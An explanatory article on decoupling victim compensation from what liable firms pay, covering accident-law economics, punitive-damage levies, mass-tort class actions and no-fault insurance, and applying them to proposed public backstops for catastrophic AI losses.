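# Decoupling Victim Compensation from Deterrence in Catastrophe Liability

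## Why can paying victims in full weaken a firm's reason to be careful?

Decoupled liability is a legal arrangement in which the state sets separately what the victims of an accident receive and what the firm responsible pays. In an ordinary lawsuit, which is coupled liability, the court orders the injurer to pay the victim, so the two sums are the same apart from legal costs. Decoupling them lets a public fund pay victims quickly and in full, then charge the firm for all, part or none of the amount. Decoupling matters most for catastrophes, where one accident can harm thousands of people and cost more than insurers will cover. Governments have created funds for oil spills, asbestos disease, wildfires and nuclear accidents, and several authors now propose government cover for catastrophic losses from artificial intelligence.

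Firms try to prevent accidents in large part because they would have to pay for the harm. If the public compensates the victims instead and doesn't charge the firm, the victims are still paid in full, but another accident becomes more likely.

### Compensation and deterrence

Accident law, which in English-speaking countries is mostly tort law, compensates people who are harmed and deters accidents by giving anyone who expects to pay for them a reason to avoid them. Most lawyers, judges and probably most citizens regard compensation as the main purpose, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). The American appeals judge Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that before the 1960s the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Then the economist Ronald Coase and the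 legal scholar Guido Calabresi pointed out that liability also changes what people do. In his 1970 book, Calabresi treated the main function of accident law as reducing the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them.

Shavell goes further and argues that compensation is no longer a primary purpose of liability. Before insurance markets developed in the later nineteenth century, a lawsuit was often the only way for a victim to get money. Today private and social insurance could compensate victims about as well without lawsuits, so liability's contribution is the incentive to be safe.

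Relying on victims' own insurance works better for car crashes than for catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) reviews behavioural research finding that people buy too little insurance against rare, very large losses. Victims of a catastrophe may therefore be uninsured, which strengthens the case for a public fund.

Posner cites a small but growing body of research finding that liability for carelessness reduces accidents, partly through insurance premiums. Most of the studies he lists concern driving, where accidents are frequent and insurers can learn from a driver's record. The argument that liability also deters carelessness when an industry may see a disaster only once in a generation relies more on theory.

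### The accident model

The theory starts from a simple model, which Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A firm spends an amount c on care. The probability of an accident, p(c), falls as c rises, and an accident does harm h. The cost to society is what the firm spends on care plus the harm to expect on average:

c + p(c)h

The best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus expected harm, which is usually not the level that makes accidents as rare as possible. In an example of Shavell's, an accident does harm of 100. With no care, its probability is 15%, for a total cost of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because moving to high care costs 3 more and prevents only 2 of expected harm.

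A firm, however, minimises its own costs. If it never pays for accidents, its only cost is c, and it does best by spending nothing. Two legal rules can correct this:

- Strict liability is liability for harm caused, even if the injurer took reasonable care. The firm pays h after every accident, so its own expected cost becomes c + p(c)h, the same total that society wants to minimise, and it picks moderate care.
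- Negligence is liability only for an injurer who failed to take reasonable care. If the courts define reasonable care as the moderate level, a firm that spends 3 owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that spends nothing faces an expected bill of 15. It spends the 3.

Firms take the same care under both rules, but victims receive different compensation. Under strict liability, they receive h. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, every firm is careful, so no firm is liable and the victims of the remaining accidents receive no compensation from firms.

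Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence they must also work out which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they worked, and Shavell suggests that this may be especially hard when firms use new technologies. The rules also affect how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Under negligence, a careful firm pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that happen anyway, so it expands further than it would if it bore the full cost. Under strict liability it pays for both, which restrains the scale of the business as well as the way it operates.

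The basic model assumes that victims can do nothing to prevent the accident, which is not always true. Posner mentions evidence that workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault, may have raised injury rates by making workers less careful. But the assumption is reasonable for catastrophes, because people such as those living downwind of a reactor have much less influence over their own risk.

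### Award, charge and the gap between them

Any arrangement of this kind involves three flows of money. The award is what the victim receives, and the charge is what the responsible firm pays. The third flow is the difference between them, which the state pays when the award is larger and keeps when the charge is larger. Under coupled liability, this difference is zero.

A firm chooses its spending on care, c, to minimise c + p(c)K, where p(c) is the probability of an accident and K is the charge the firm faces after one. The victim's award does not appear in this expression, so a generous award does not by itself make the firm careless. But private law collects the charge through lawsuits, which victims bring to get paid. A victim whom a fund has already paid in full has little reason to sue, so unless somebody else pursues the firm, K falls to zero once the award reaches the full harm,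 h.

Shavell identifies the same problem with victims who receive insurance benefits or gifts. The right award for them is only the loss that remains, yet the injurer must still pay the entire loss if the incentive is to survive. His remedy is a fine, payable to the state, on top of the award. (The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che had already published a formal model in 1991 in which the two sums differ by design.)

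A liability cap, a legal limit on what the firm must pay, directly lowers the firm's expected liability. In a second example from Shavell, there is a 10% chance of an accident if the firm takes no care, and the accident does harm of 100 four times in five and 500 one time in five. The expected harm is 18, but if the law limits liability to 100, the firm's expected liability is only 10. The firm then has no financial reason to buy a precaution that costs 15 and prevents the accident altogether, even though the precaution is worth buying for society.

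A cap alone leaves the victims of the larger accident 400 short. A backstop, which is a government promise to pay losses above what firms and private insurers cover, makes up the difference. The victims' award returns to 500 while the firm's charge stays at 100, so the firm's incentive to be careful remains as weak as it was under the cap alone. The backstop also removes the most visible objection to the cap, which is that victims are not paid in full.

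The firm receives a subsidy equal to the part of the expected harm from its activity that it does not pay for, before or after an accident. Here the subsidy is 18 minus 10, or 8. A firm can shrink its subsidy by paying the government a premium in advance, but this restores the incentive for care only if safer firms pay less. According to Trout, the US government's terrorism and nuclear programmes charge essentially flat rates.

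A subsidy can arise without any statute, because governments cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. Firms know this and take less care as a result, a problem Trout discusses as "charity hazard". Trout also notes that governments often fail to charge for the protection.

### Proposals to backstop AI losses

Private insurance for AI is limited. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It also gives a reported figure of about $300 million for OpenAI's own coverage. Its proposals include a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, to be prepared now and introduced in stages.

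The model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on liability for nuclear accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe its three layers: private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government stands behind the rest. They suggest a comparable structure for AI. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, a business that a backstop would help.)

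Both documents acknowledge this danger and contrast the nuclear scheme with the federal terrorism programme created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. The comparison is imperfect, because the moral hazard that Trout reports arose among insurers, not among firms whose conduct causes the accidents. He also credits the terrorism and nuclear programmes with drawing more private insurance into their markets, which puts more private money at risk.

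The better argument for a backstop is that the government is already the insurer of last resort and gets nothing for it. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise would let it demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return. CSIS adds that federal money should cover losses beyond the industry's own capital, not replace that capital. This preserves the charge for losses within the private layers of coverage. For losses above those layers, the developer's incentive to be careful still depends on whether anyone bills it afterwards.

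American policy has made this question more pressing. Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (October 2026) that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, setting up conflicts over who pays. A backstop that lowers what firms are charged would weaken liability as a means of enforcing safety.

### A $10 billion accident

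Suppose a firm worth $20 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The firm can cut that chance to 1% by spending $60 million a year. This would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, for an annual net gain to society of $40 million.

Assume the firm owes its charge whether or not it was careful, as under strict liability. The precaution saves the firm 1% of the charge each year, and the firm compares that saving with the $60 million cost.

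| Arrangement | Award | Charge | Gap met by the state | Firm's yearly saving from the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled liability, paid in full | $10 billion | $10 billion | None | $100 million | Yes |
| Cap of $5 billion, no backstop | $5 billion | $5 billion | None | $50 million | No |
| Cap of $5 billion with a backstop | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | No |
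| Fund pays and never charges the firm | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion | Nothing | No |
| Fund pays, then recovers everything | $10 billion | $10 billion | None, once the firm has repaid | $100 million | Yes |

In the fourth row, the victims are fully compensated, but the yearly chance of an accident stays at 2% and the firm receives a subsidy of $200 million a year. In the last row, the victims are also fully compensated, but the firm takes the precaution because it must pay $10 billion whether the money goes to the victims or to the fund that paid them.

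A fund can change the firm's decision without recovering everything it pays to victims. The firm breaks even on the precaution when the charge is $6 billion, which is a recovery rate (the share of its payments to victims that the fund gets back) of 60%. At 70% the firm takes the precaution, though the public still carries $30 million a year of expected harm. The threshold rises with the price of the precaution. A precaution that cost $90 million would still be worth taking for society, but the firm would take it only if the recovery rate were above 90%.

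If the charge depends on fault, the fund can bill only a firm that skipped the precaution. Taking the precaution then removes the whole expected charge instead of half of it, so any charge above $3 billion is enough. The $5 billion cap that fails in the table would work here, provided the court knows that the precaution existed and that the firm lacked it. But the fund recovers nothing when a careful firm has an accident anyway.

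Defenders of caps can answer the second and third rows by pointing out that a firm's solvency already limits what it pays. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that a cap therefore adds little moral hazard, and recommends compulsory insurance with a cap well above what the liable firm could be expected to pay. A cap that high doesn't reduce what the firm can actually lose. But the firm in the example could pay the full $10 billion, so a $5 billion cap halves its potential loss.

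The result in the last row depends on three conditions. First, somebody must identify the firm as the cause. If that happened after only half of such accidents, the expected saving would drop to $50 million and the firm would skip the precaution, unless the charge rose to compensate. Shavell calculates that the charge should be about twice the harm when a suit has a 50% chance of success. Second, the fund must charge the firm in full. This requires a right of recourse, which is a legal right to recover from the responsible party what the fund paid victims, and the fund must be willing to use it. Third, the firm must be able to pay. A firm worth $4 billion could lose no more than that in the same accident, so the precaution would save it $40 million a year and cost it $60 million.

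## What does the economic theory of decoupled liability show?

The economists who first worked out decoupled liability wanted to save legal costs. They usually proposed paying victims less than the firm paid and letting the state keep the rest. The same theory covers the reverse case, in which the state adds to the award. It implies that for very large losses the award should exceed what the firm pays, because a bigger award brings more lawsuits. That effect matters much less once a public fund pays victims who haven't sued.

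### Antitrust origins

US antitrust law, which forbids price-fixing and other restraints on competition, lets private plaintiffs collect treble damages, or three times what they lost. The Cato Institute's *Private Antitrust Enforcement* counts 1,100 private cases in 1984 and 55 public ones. It also cites an estimate by the economists Steven Salop and Lawrence White that each private case cost $200,000 to $250,000 to litigate, for a total of about $250 million a year.

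Treble damages raise what a violator expects to pay, which helps offset the chance of never being caught. They also give plaintiffs a reason to bring expensive cases. The amount that deters violations may not be the amount that attracts the right number of suits.

Schwartz (1980), in *Overview of the Economics of Antitrust Enforcement*, treated antitrust enforcement as a problem of minimising three costs: the harm from violations, the cost of catching and trying offenders, and the cost of the sanctions. The "price" of a violation is the sanction multiplied by the probability of enforcement. If the price is too low, firms do too much harm, and if it is too high, enforcement costs more than it is worth. Schwartz also argued that independent private prosecutors, mainly lawyers working for a financial reward, would be more effective than public officials, who have no immediate incentive to go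 to court.

In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), Richard Posner and the economist William Landes studied a system of private enforcement in which anyone who catches a violator may keep the fine. They concluded that it would produce too much enforcement and that a tax on the enforcers might be desirable. Mitchell Polinsky replied in 1980 that it could also produce too little, in which case enforcers would need a subsidy. With either a tax or a subsidy, the enforcer's reward would differ from the violator's fine.

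Salop and White apparently gave decoupling its name in a 1986 article on private antitrust suits. In *Detrebling versus Decoupling Antitrust Damages*, Polinsky (1986) compared two reforms of treble damages. The first would reduce both what the defendant pays and what the plaintiff receives to single damages, while the second would reduce only the plaintiff's award. Polinsky favoured the second approach, decoupling, and showed that the best award could be more or less than the defendant's payment, but listed further issues to settle before it could be recommended in practice.

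### The formal model

In the standard treatment, *Decoupling Liability*, Polinsky and Che (1991) moved the argument from a setting where anyone can enforce the law to ordinary litigation, where normally only the victim can sue.

The model uses Shavell's notation, in which c is the firm's spending on care, p(c) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. Each accident harms one person. A victim who sues always wins, as under strict liability, and receives an award x. The firm then pays a charge y and its own legal costs b. The charge can't exceed a ceiling m, which may reflect the firm's wealth or a view of what is fair.

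Potential victims differ in what a lawsuit would cost them, because their time is worth different amounts or their lawyers charge different fees. A victim with legal costs a sues only if a is less than x. F(x) is the proportion of potential victims whose legal costs are below x, so it is also the probability that an accident leads to a suit. The firm therefore chooses its care to minimise

c + p(c)F(x)(y + b)

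The award matters to the firm only through F(x). A larger award makes a suit more likely, which makes the firm more careful.

Society's costs now include both sides' expected legal costs:

c + p(c)[h + A(x) + F(x)b]

Here A(x) is the victim's expected legal cost per accident, counting victims who don't sue as spending nothing. It equals the integral of a·f(a) from 0 to x, where f is the density of F. The total excludes the award and the charge themselves because they only transfer money between parties. The problem is to choose x and y to minimise this total, given that the firm and the victims each act in their own interest.

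### Why the charge should be as high as possible

Polinsky and Che prove that the best charge is always the ceiling, m. Suppose that it were some lower figure, y₀, together with an award x₀. Raise the charge to m, and cut the award to a level x₁ at which

F(x₁)(m + b) = F(x₀)(y₀ + b)

Because x₁ is lower than x₀, fewer victims sue. The firm pays more in each suit, so its expected cost per accident is the same as before and it takes the same care. Expected harm therefore doesn't change, but both sides spend less on lawyers because there are fewer suits. Total costs have fallen, so y₀ can't have been the best charge. The same argument applies to any charge below m.

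For example, suppose victims' legal costs are spread evenly between zero and $2 million and the firm's own legal costs are close to zero. Under coupled liability with an award and charge of $1 million, half of victims sue, at an average legal cost of $500,000, so the expected legal cost is $250,000 per accident. If the award falls to $500,000 and the charge rises to $2 million, only a quarter of victims sue, at an average legal cost of $250,000. The expected legal cost falls to $62,500 per accident, while the firm still expects to pay $500,000.

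| Award | Charge | Victims who sue | Firm's expected charge per accident | Victims' expected legal costs per accident | Victims' expected receipts per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| $500,000 | $2 million | 25% | $500,000 | $62,500 | $125,000 |
| $250,000 | $4 million | 12.5% | $500,000 | $15,625 | $31,250 |

The firm is equally careful in all three rows, and the last row has the lowest cost to society in the model. It is also by far the worst for victims, seven out of eight of whom get nothing. This is not a loss in the model because it assumes that victims are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, and that a dollar in the treasury is worth as much as a dollar in a victim's hands.

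Polinsky and Che compare their result with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of fines. Becker observed that a government can achieve the same deterrence by catching many offenders and fining them lightly or by catching few and fining them heavily, and that the second method needs fewer police. Similarly, a high charge reduces the number of private suits needed for the same deterrence.

Critics of Becker pointed out that governments rarely impose fines as large as an offender's entire wealth, and Polinsky and Che accept that a similar criticism applies to their work. One explanation is risk aversion. If firms or their owners dislike gambles, a small chance of a ruinous charge is itself a burden on them, and a lower charge with more frequent suits may be better. The proof also assumes that rare large payments deter as well as frequent small ones. This assumption fails when a firm can't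 pay the large sum, which is one reason the model needs a ceiling on the charge.

If a negligence rule works perfectly, no firm is liable, so there are no damages to decouple. In practice, firms are unsure what the standard requires and courts are unsure what a firm did, so a more careful firm is less likely to lose but can still face a suit. Polinsky and Che argue that with this uncertainty, decoupling saves legal costs under negligence too.

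### When the award should exceed the charge

Once the charge has reached its ceiling, the state can make the firm more careful only by raising the award, which increases the number of suits. Polinsky and Che find the best award by balancing the benefits of a small increase against its costs:

−p′(c)c′(x)[h + A(x) + F(x)b] = c′(x) + p(c)f(x)(x + b)

In this equation, p′(c) is the change in accident probability from a little more care, and c′(x) is the extra care from a slightly larger award. The left side is the benefit of having fewer accidents, which reduces harm and lawsuits. The right side is the cost, which is the firm's extra spending on care plus the extra legal costs. The last term contains x because a victim for whom suing is barely worthwhile has legal costs equal to the award.

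The harm, h, appears only on the left. When the harm is small, care is worth little and lawsuits are a waste, so the best award approaches zero. As the harm grows, it becomes worth paying for more suits, and the best award rises without limit while the charge stays at m. Above some level of harm, the award therefore exceeds the charge, and the state pays the difference.

Suppose that victims' legal costs are again spread evenly up to $2 million, but the firm can pay no more than $500,000. It has a 2% chance of an accident each year and can cut that to 1% by spending $2,000. Because this lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the firm will spend the money only if it expects an accident to cost it at least $200,000. If it pays $500,000 when a victim sues, 40% of victims must sue to reach that amount, which requires an award of $800,000. The state pays the remaining $300,000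 of each award.

If an accident does $20 million of harm, the arrangement is well worth it, because the precaution prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year and costs $2,000, plus about $1,600 in expected legal costs. If an accident does only $100,000 of harm, the precaution isn't worth $2,000 and the best award is zero. The best award rises above zero once harm exceeds $360,000. A victim whose loss is just above that level receives more than twice what they lost, while a victim who lost $20 million receives 4% of it. (If the firm had further precautions to choose from, the best award could keep rising with the harm.) The award in this model is a payment for bringing a lawsuit, so it would equal the victim's loss only by coincidence.

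This limits how far the result applies to disaster funds. In the model, topping up victims' compensation is valuable only because it persuades more victims to sue, and a fund that pays every victim automatically removes those suits. The firm's care then depends on the charge and on how likely the fund is to pursue the firm and win, whatever the victims receive. So the result doesn't justify topping up compensation through such a fund, even when the losses are large and the firm can't pay them all. The case for a generous fund has to rest on the value of compensating people, which Polinsky and Che's result doesn't address.

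The reasoning about the charge does carry over to a fund. For harms that a firm can afford several times over, a fund could save money by pursuing only some accidents and charging a multiple of the harm in each. It can't do this when the harm exceeds the ceiling, because a firm that pays the maximum after every accident still pays less than the harm it does. Each accident the fund doesn't pursue adds to that shortfall.

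The result also depends on the assumption of one victim per accident. If 1,000 people each lose $20 million and the firm is worth $2 billion, 100 successful claims for full compensation use up everything the firm has. A larger award that leads the other 900 victims to sue adds legal costs but can't raise the total the firm pays. For a catastrophe of this kind, the model's reason for topping up awards would largely disappear even without a fund.

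Another argument for separating the charge from the award takes the value of compensation into account. Polinsky and Che describe it as widely recognised in earlier work, including Shavell's. Some harms, such as pain and suffering, don't reduce a victim's income or create bills. If they also don't much change how useful extra money is to the victim, money is poor insurance against them, and the best award is relatively small. The charge should still reflect how much the victim would have valued avoiding the harm. An accident that causes many deaths and injuries could therefore justify a charge well above the awards, even if the state compensated every financial loss in full.

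### Invented claims, settlements and information

Topping up awards creates an incentive to invent accidents. In the example above, the state adds $300,000 of public money to the award in each successful suit. Polinsky and Che suggest that if criminal penalties can't deter false claims, the state may have to narrow the gap between the award and the charge. A reactor accident is harder to invent than a private injury, but people can still invent or exaggerate losses from a real disaster.

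Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and decoupling changes the bargaining. When the victim's award is below the firm's charge, both sides can always gain by settling. The victim will accept any amount above the award minus the legal costs that settling saves, and the firm will pay up to the charge plus its own savings. When the award is above the charge, there may be no amount that both would accept. If a victim expects $800,000 at trial and the firm will pay at most $500,000 to settle, the case goes to court unless settling saves the victim at least $300,000 in legal costs.

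The state can fix this by topping up settlements as well, in this example by $300,000. The firm then pays the same as it would at trial, and both sides save legal costs. But the court must be able to see the settlement terms, which is realistic mainly in class actions, where one suit covers many victims and a judge often has to approve the deal.

Polinsky and Che assume that the victim makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. In the second row of the table, a victim who would win only $500,000 at trial can then demand about $2 million, because that is what a trial would cost the firm. This preserves the firm's incentive, but the victim receives money meant for the state. If the firm makes the final offer instead, it can settle for $500,000 or less and avoid the $2 million charge. Its expected payment then falls from $500,000 per accident to at most $125,000. Polinsky and Che concede that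 the state might want to discourage settlements in that case, and they credit Schwartz with noticing the danger first. Bargaining power usually lies between these extremes, so a high nominal charge may overstate what firms expect to pay.

To design the best system, an agency would also have to know how the award affects the number of suits, how the risk of a suit affects care, how care affects accidents, and which cases would settle. Polinsky and Che answer that rough estimates are enough, and that choosing the best level of coupled liability requires essentially the same information. They propose a rule of thumb in which plaintiffs receive a fraction of the charge when losses are low and a multiple of it when losses are high.

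### Laws that split punitive damages

Several American states already decouple punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. When Polinsky and Che wrote, plaintiffs kept 67% of these damages in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in certain circumstances, 25% in Iowa. The rest went to the state treasury or to a public fund, such as one for medical assistance in Florida. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2004) describes Indiana's rule, which allowed punitive damages of up to three times the compensatory sum and gave plaintiffs a quarter of them. The remainder went to a fund for victims of violent crime.

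A law that takes part of the plaintiff's award carries out only half of the reform that Polinsky and Che analysed. It weakens plaintiffs' incentive to sue but doesn't offset this by raising the amount defendants pay. Unless courts or legislators also increase punitive damages, firms can expect to pay less than before.

Kahan and Tuckman (1995), in *Special Levies on Punitive Damages*, studied these laws with a model in which the parties also decide how much to spend on a case. If a case goes to trial, the levy leaves the plaintiff with less to gain, so the plaintiff spends less, hires fewer experts and presents a weaker case. The defendant can then expect to pay less. The levy therefore reduces both legal costs and deterrence by more than a simple count of lawsuits would suggest. Its effect on settlements could go either way.

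The results change when lawyers and clients have different interests. Kahan and Tuckman find that some kinds of levy then have no effect on legal spending, settlements or what the defendant expects to pay. This could happen if a lawyer controls the case and earns a percentage of the full damages, because a levy on the client's share gives the lawyer no reason to work less hard. Such a levy would raise money for the state without reducing legal costs or weakening deterrence.

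### The cost of fighting over larger sums

Kahan and Tuckman provisionally agreed with Polinsky and Che that a lower award combined with a higher charge could save legal costs, since plaintiffs spend less on a case when they stand to win less. Choi and Sanchirico object that this leaves out the higher charge's effect on defendants, who spend more because they stand to lose more.

They cite data from James Kakalik and colleagues on how lawyers' hours vary with the money at stake. Among cases that took at least nine months to close, the median number of hours was over two and a half times as high in cases worth more than $500,000 as in smaller ones, and the mean was almost four times as high. Larger cases may also be more complicated, so the data don't isolate the effect of the stakes, but they are evidence against treating the cost of a lawsuit as fixed.

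The objection depends on how the award and the charge affect deterrence. If the firm has a 50% chance of losing, an extra dollar on the charge adds 50 cents to its expected loss, whether the case is large or small. The firm will also spend more on its defence, but at the margin this does not change its total expected loss, because it was already spending up to the point where another dollar on lawyers saved a dollar of expected charge. The extra defence spending is still a real cost to society.

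Cutting the award leads the plaintiff to put less effort into the case, which makes the firm less likely to lose. Choi and Sanchirico compare a firm facing a charge of $50 with one facing a charge of $5 million. A drop of one percentage point in the chance of losing is worth 50 cents to the first firm and $50,000 to the second. To restore the second firm's incentive, a court would have to raise its charge by roughly $100,000, and the firm would respond by spending more on its defence. That added spending can exceed what the plaintiff saved by putting in less effort.

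The comparison alone is less decisive than it looks because it assumes the same one-point fall in both cases, yet a given cut in the award might barely change how a plaintiff fights for $5 million. The increase needed to restore deterrence is also the same proportion of the stakes in both cases, about 2%. The formal model provides a stronger argument, based on how much extra legal spending it takes to add one dollar to the firm's expected loss.

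- Raising the award adds legal costs of x/y for each dollar of deterrence, where x is the award and y the charge. The plaintiff spends another dollar on evidence only if it brings in another dollar of expected award. The same evidence adds at least a dollar to the firm's expected loss when the charge is at least as large as the award. So the cost is never more than $1 while the award is no higher than the charge.
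- Raising the charge adds legal costs equal to the firm's extra defence spending divided by its probability of losing. If another dollar of charge leads to 60 cents of defence spending and the firm has a 50% chance of losing, each dollar of deterrence costs $1.20.

The second cost grows with the stakes. A firm uses the cheapest evidence first, so each further improvement in its defence costs more than the last. Under fairly general assumptions about the cost of evidence, the cost of deterrence through the charge can rise without limit. When it passes $1, lowering the charge and raising the award achieves the same deterrence for less. Choi and Sanchirico conclude that if a rich defendant should pay a large charge, the plaintiff should receive at least as much.

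Both models therefore support large awards in cases with very large losses, but for different reasons. In Polinsky and Che's model, the award exceeds the charge only because the charge has reached its maximum. Choi and Sanchirico (2002) point out in the earlier working paper that courts rarely take everything a defendant owns, so most policy debates concern charges that could still rise. Their objection applies to such charges too, and it holds when cases settle, when the loser pays both sides' costs, and when plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings. It is stronger in the last case because the lawyer pays for all the evidence but receives only part of the award, and so spends less to produce a given amount of deterrence.

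The conclusion depends on some restrictive assumptions. In the published model, neither side's spending changes how much the other side wants to spend. When that isn't so, "almost anything can happen", according to the paper. The state in the model also controls the number of lawsuits with a separate filing fee, so the award only has to govern how hard plaintiffs fight. Without an adjustable fee, the result holds if changes within existing lawsuits matter more than changes in their number. In the working paper's numerical examples, which don't allow the award to exceed the charge, the two become equal once the required deterrence is high enough. Making the firm's evidence twice as expensive as the plaintiff's widened the range of cases in which a lower award was better.

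For a public fund, this objection matters mainly because a large charge gives the firm a strong reason to fight liability. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, reducing the chance of liability by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the firm, and a fund that has taken over the claims will face a defence on that scale. How hard the fund fights depends on its legal budget and on what its managers gain from winning, rather than on the victims' awards. If the fund can't match the firm's effort, the expected charge will be less than the full harm, even if the law sets the charge equal to it.

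### One judgment for the firm and another for the victims

The models discussed so far involve one victim and one lawsuit at a time. The Harvard law professor David Rosenberg starts from mass torts, in which a single product or process injures many people. Courts often refuse to let these victims sue as one class because each person's injury, exposure and losses are different. Even if a class wins on every issue its members share, the firm's final bill still depends on thousands of separate trials.

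Rosenberg (2002), in *Decoupling Deterrence and Compensation Functions in Mass Tort Class Actions*, proposes two judgments. The first would decide whether the firm is liable to the class and fix the total damages. The second, an "insurance fund judgment", would set the terms for distributing the money. The firm would know the full amount it owed after the first judgment, regardless of how long the distribution took or how many victims were eventually paid.

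*Class Actions* (Rosenberg and Scanlon, 2005) sets out the procedure in more detail. A court would combine all existing and potential claims as soon as the first injured person filed suit, and nobody could leave the class. One reason is that a single compulsory class gives the victims' side the same economies of scale as the defendant. A firm facing 10,000 similar claims can prepare one defence and use it against all of them, while lawyers who each hold a few hundred claims have less reason to spend on the common issues and can copy one another's work.

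The total charge can then be based on statistics, because the law is trying to influence a decision about a whole population. Suppose that a chemical plant exposes 10,000 people and 300 of them develop a cancer that would normally affect 200. Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the plant caused their illness, which falls short of "more likely than not". In separate trials, all 300 could lose and the firm would pay nothing. A court hearing the claims together could find 100 extra cancers and, if each does $1.5 million of harm, order the firm to pay $150 million. That is the correct charge for deterrence even though no one can identify the 100 people.

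In the second stage, the court would distribute the money according to how badly each person was hurt, regardless of the strength of their legal evidence, the law of their state or the skill of their lawyer. Rosenberg and Scanlon justify this by asking what people would choose before knowing who would be injured. Nobody would choose insurance that paid either $100,000 or $200,000 for cancer treatment, depending on a coin toss, over insurance that paid a certain $150,000. In their view, differences in the strength of legal claims are much like the coin toss. The only other factor affecting an award would be the victim's own carelessness, so that victims still have a reason to take precautions.

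In the chemical plant example, this method charges the firm the right amount but gives each of the 300 patients only $500,000, a third of their loss. Compensating them all in full would take another $300 million, which the state could add without changing the firm's incentive.

Rosenberg's use of "decoupling" thus differs from Polinsky and Che's. The firm's total payment is still meant for the victims, apart from legal fees, but the court calculates the charge and the individual awards by separate methods. Some money is left over if finding and assessing some victims would cost too much to be worthwhile. Rosenberg and Scanlon would not return unclaimed money to the firm if doing so weakened deterrence, and suggest that the money could help pay for the courts. The class's lawyers would earn fees based on the total judgment, whether or not every victim collected, giving them a reason to press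 for the full charge.

Damages can also be distributed with even less connection to individual claims. Rosenberg would let them be used to buy commercial insurance for people whom the firm had exposed to a risk but who weren't yet ill. The insurance would pay if they suffered a loss. In a later version for antitrust cases, Rosenberg (2018) proposes paying the class's net recovery to Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, so the people who were overcharged would receive no personal award. The plan relies on the premise that only the total amount the defendant pays affects deterrence. The legal scholar Russell Gold disputes this premise in a 2016 article.

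In a catastrophe, the first of the two judgments produces a single figure for the whole harm without thousands of trials. But victims receive nothing under this plan until the court has found the firm liable and the firm has paid. A public compensation fund pays victims first, and the state bears the risk that the judgment against the firm will be smaller than expected or that there will be none.

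## Can the two payments be separated without losing safety or fairness?

Two large American schemes already separate what victims receive from what injurers pay. Under no-fault motor insurance, an injured driver's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash, and the driver at fault often contributes nothing. Under workers' compensation, injured employees receive a statutory benefit, usually from an insurer, and the employer's premiums tend to rise with its injury record. Several of the more careful studies find that no-fault increased deaths, while a well-known study finds that workers' compensation reduces them.

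### No-fault motor insurance

Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt no-fault car insurance in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975. In most of them, drivers must buy insurance that covers their own losses, and they give up the right to sue over injuries below a threshold, set by either the amount of medical spending or a description of the injury's severity. Victims generally recover more of their medical bills and lost wages, and sooner, than they would through a lawsuit, but they receive less for pain and suffering.

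Thresholds for suing greatly reduce what careless drivers are charged. In *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, Hammitt and Rolph (1985) used insurance claims and found that even modest thresholds halved the number of people who won damages, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, later claims data showed that 70% of crash victims in no-fault states could not sue, with the share ranging from 48% in Massachusetts to 79% in Hawaii.

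For a crash below the threshold, no-fault therefore resembles a fund that pays victims and never charges the firm. A death normally passes the threshold, so a driver who kills someone can still be sued. Researchers still count deaths because they rarely go unreported. They are testing whether drivers who expect to pay less for minor crashes become less careful in general and cause more fatal crashes as a result.

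The economist Elisabeth Landes concluded in 1982 that this had happened in the United States. Jeffrey O'Connell, who had called for no-fault in a 1965 study with Robert Keeton, published a reply with Saul Levmore the next year. They called hers "a faulty study" in the title, which is listed in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics' *No-Fault Compensation Systems*. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund then re-ran her regressions on a longer dataset and found the opposite effect. Two other studies found no significant effect, according to Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003).

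No-fault and liability states are hard to compare because states chose their own laws. Between 1982 and 1994 the fatal accident rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in the others, but the others also had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and poorer emergency services. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) adjusted for such differences and for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because their accident rates were already high. The version of the analysis that Knowledge at Wharton summarised put fatality rates between 5.5% and 9.9% higher under no-fault than they would have been under ordinary liability. The published article extends the data back to 1968. Because the result reverses the raw comparison, it depends heavily on the adjustments being right.

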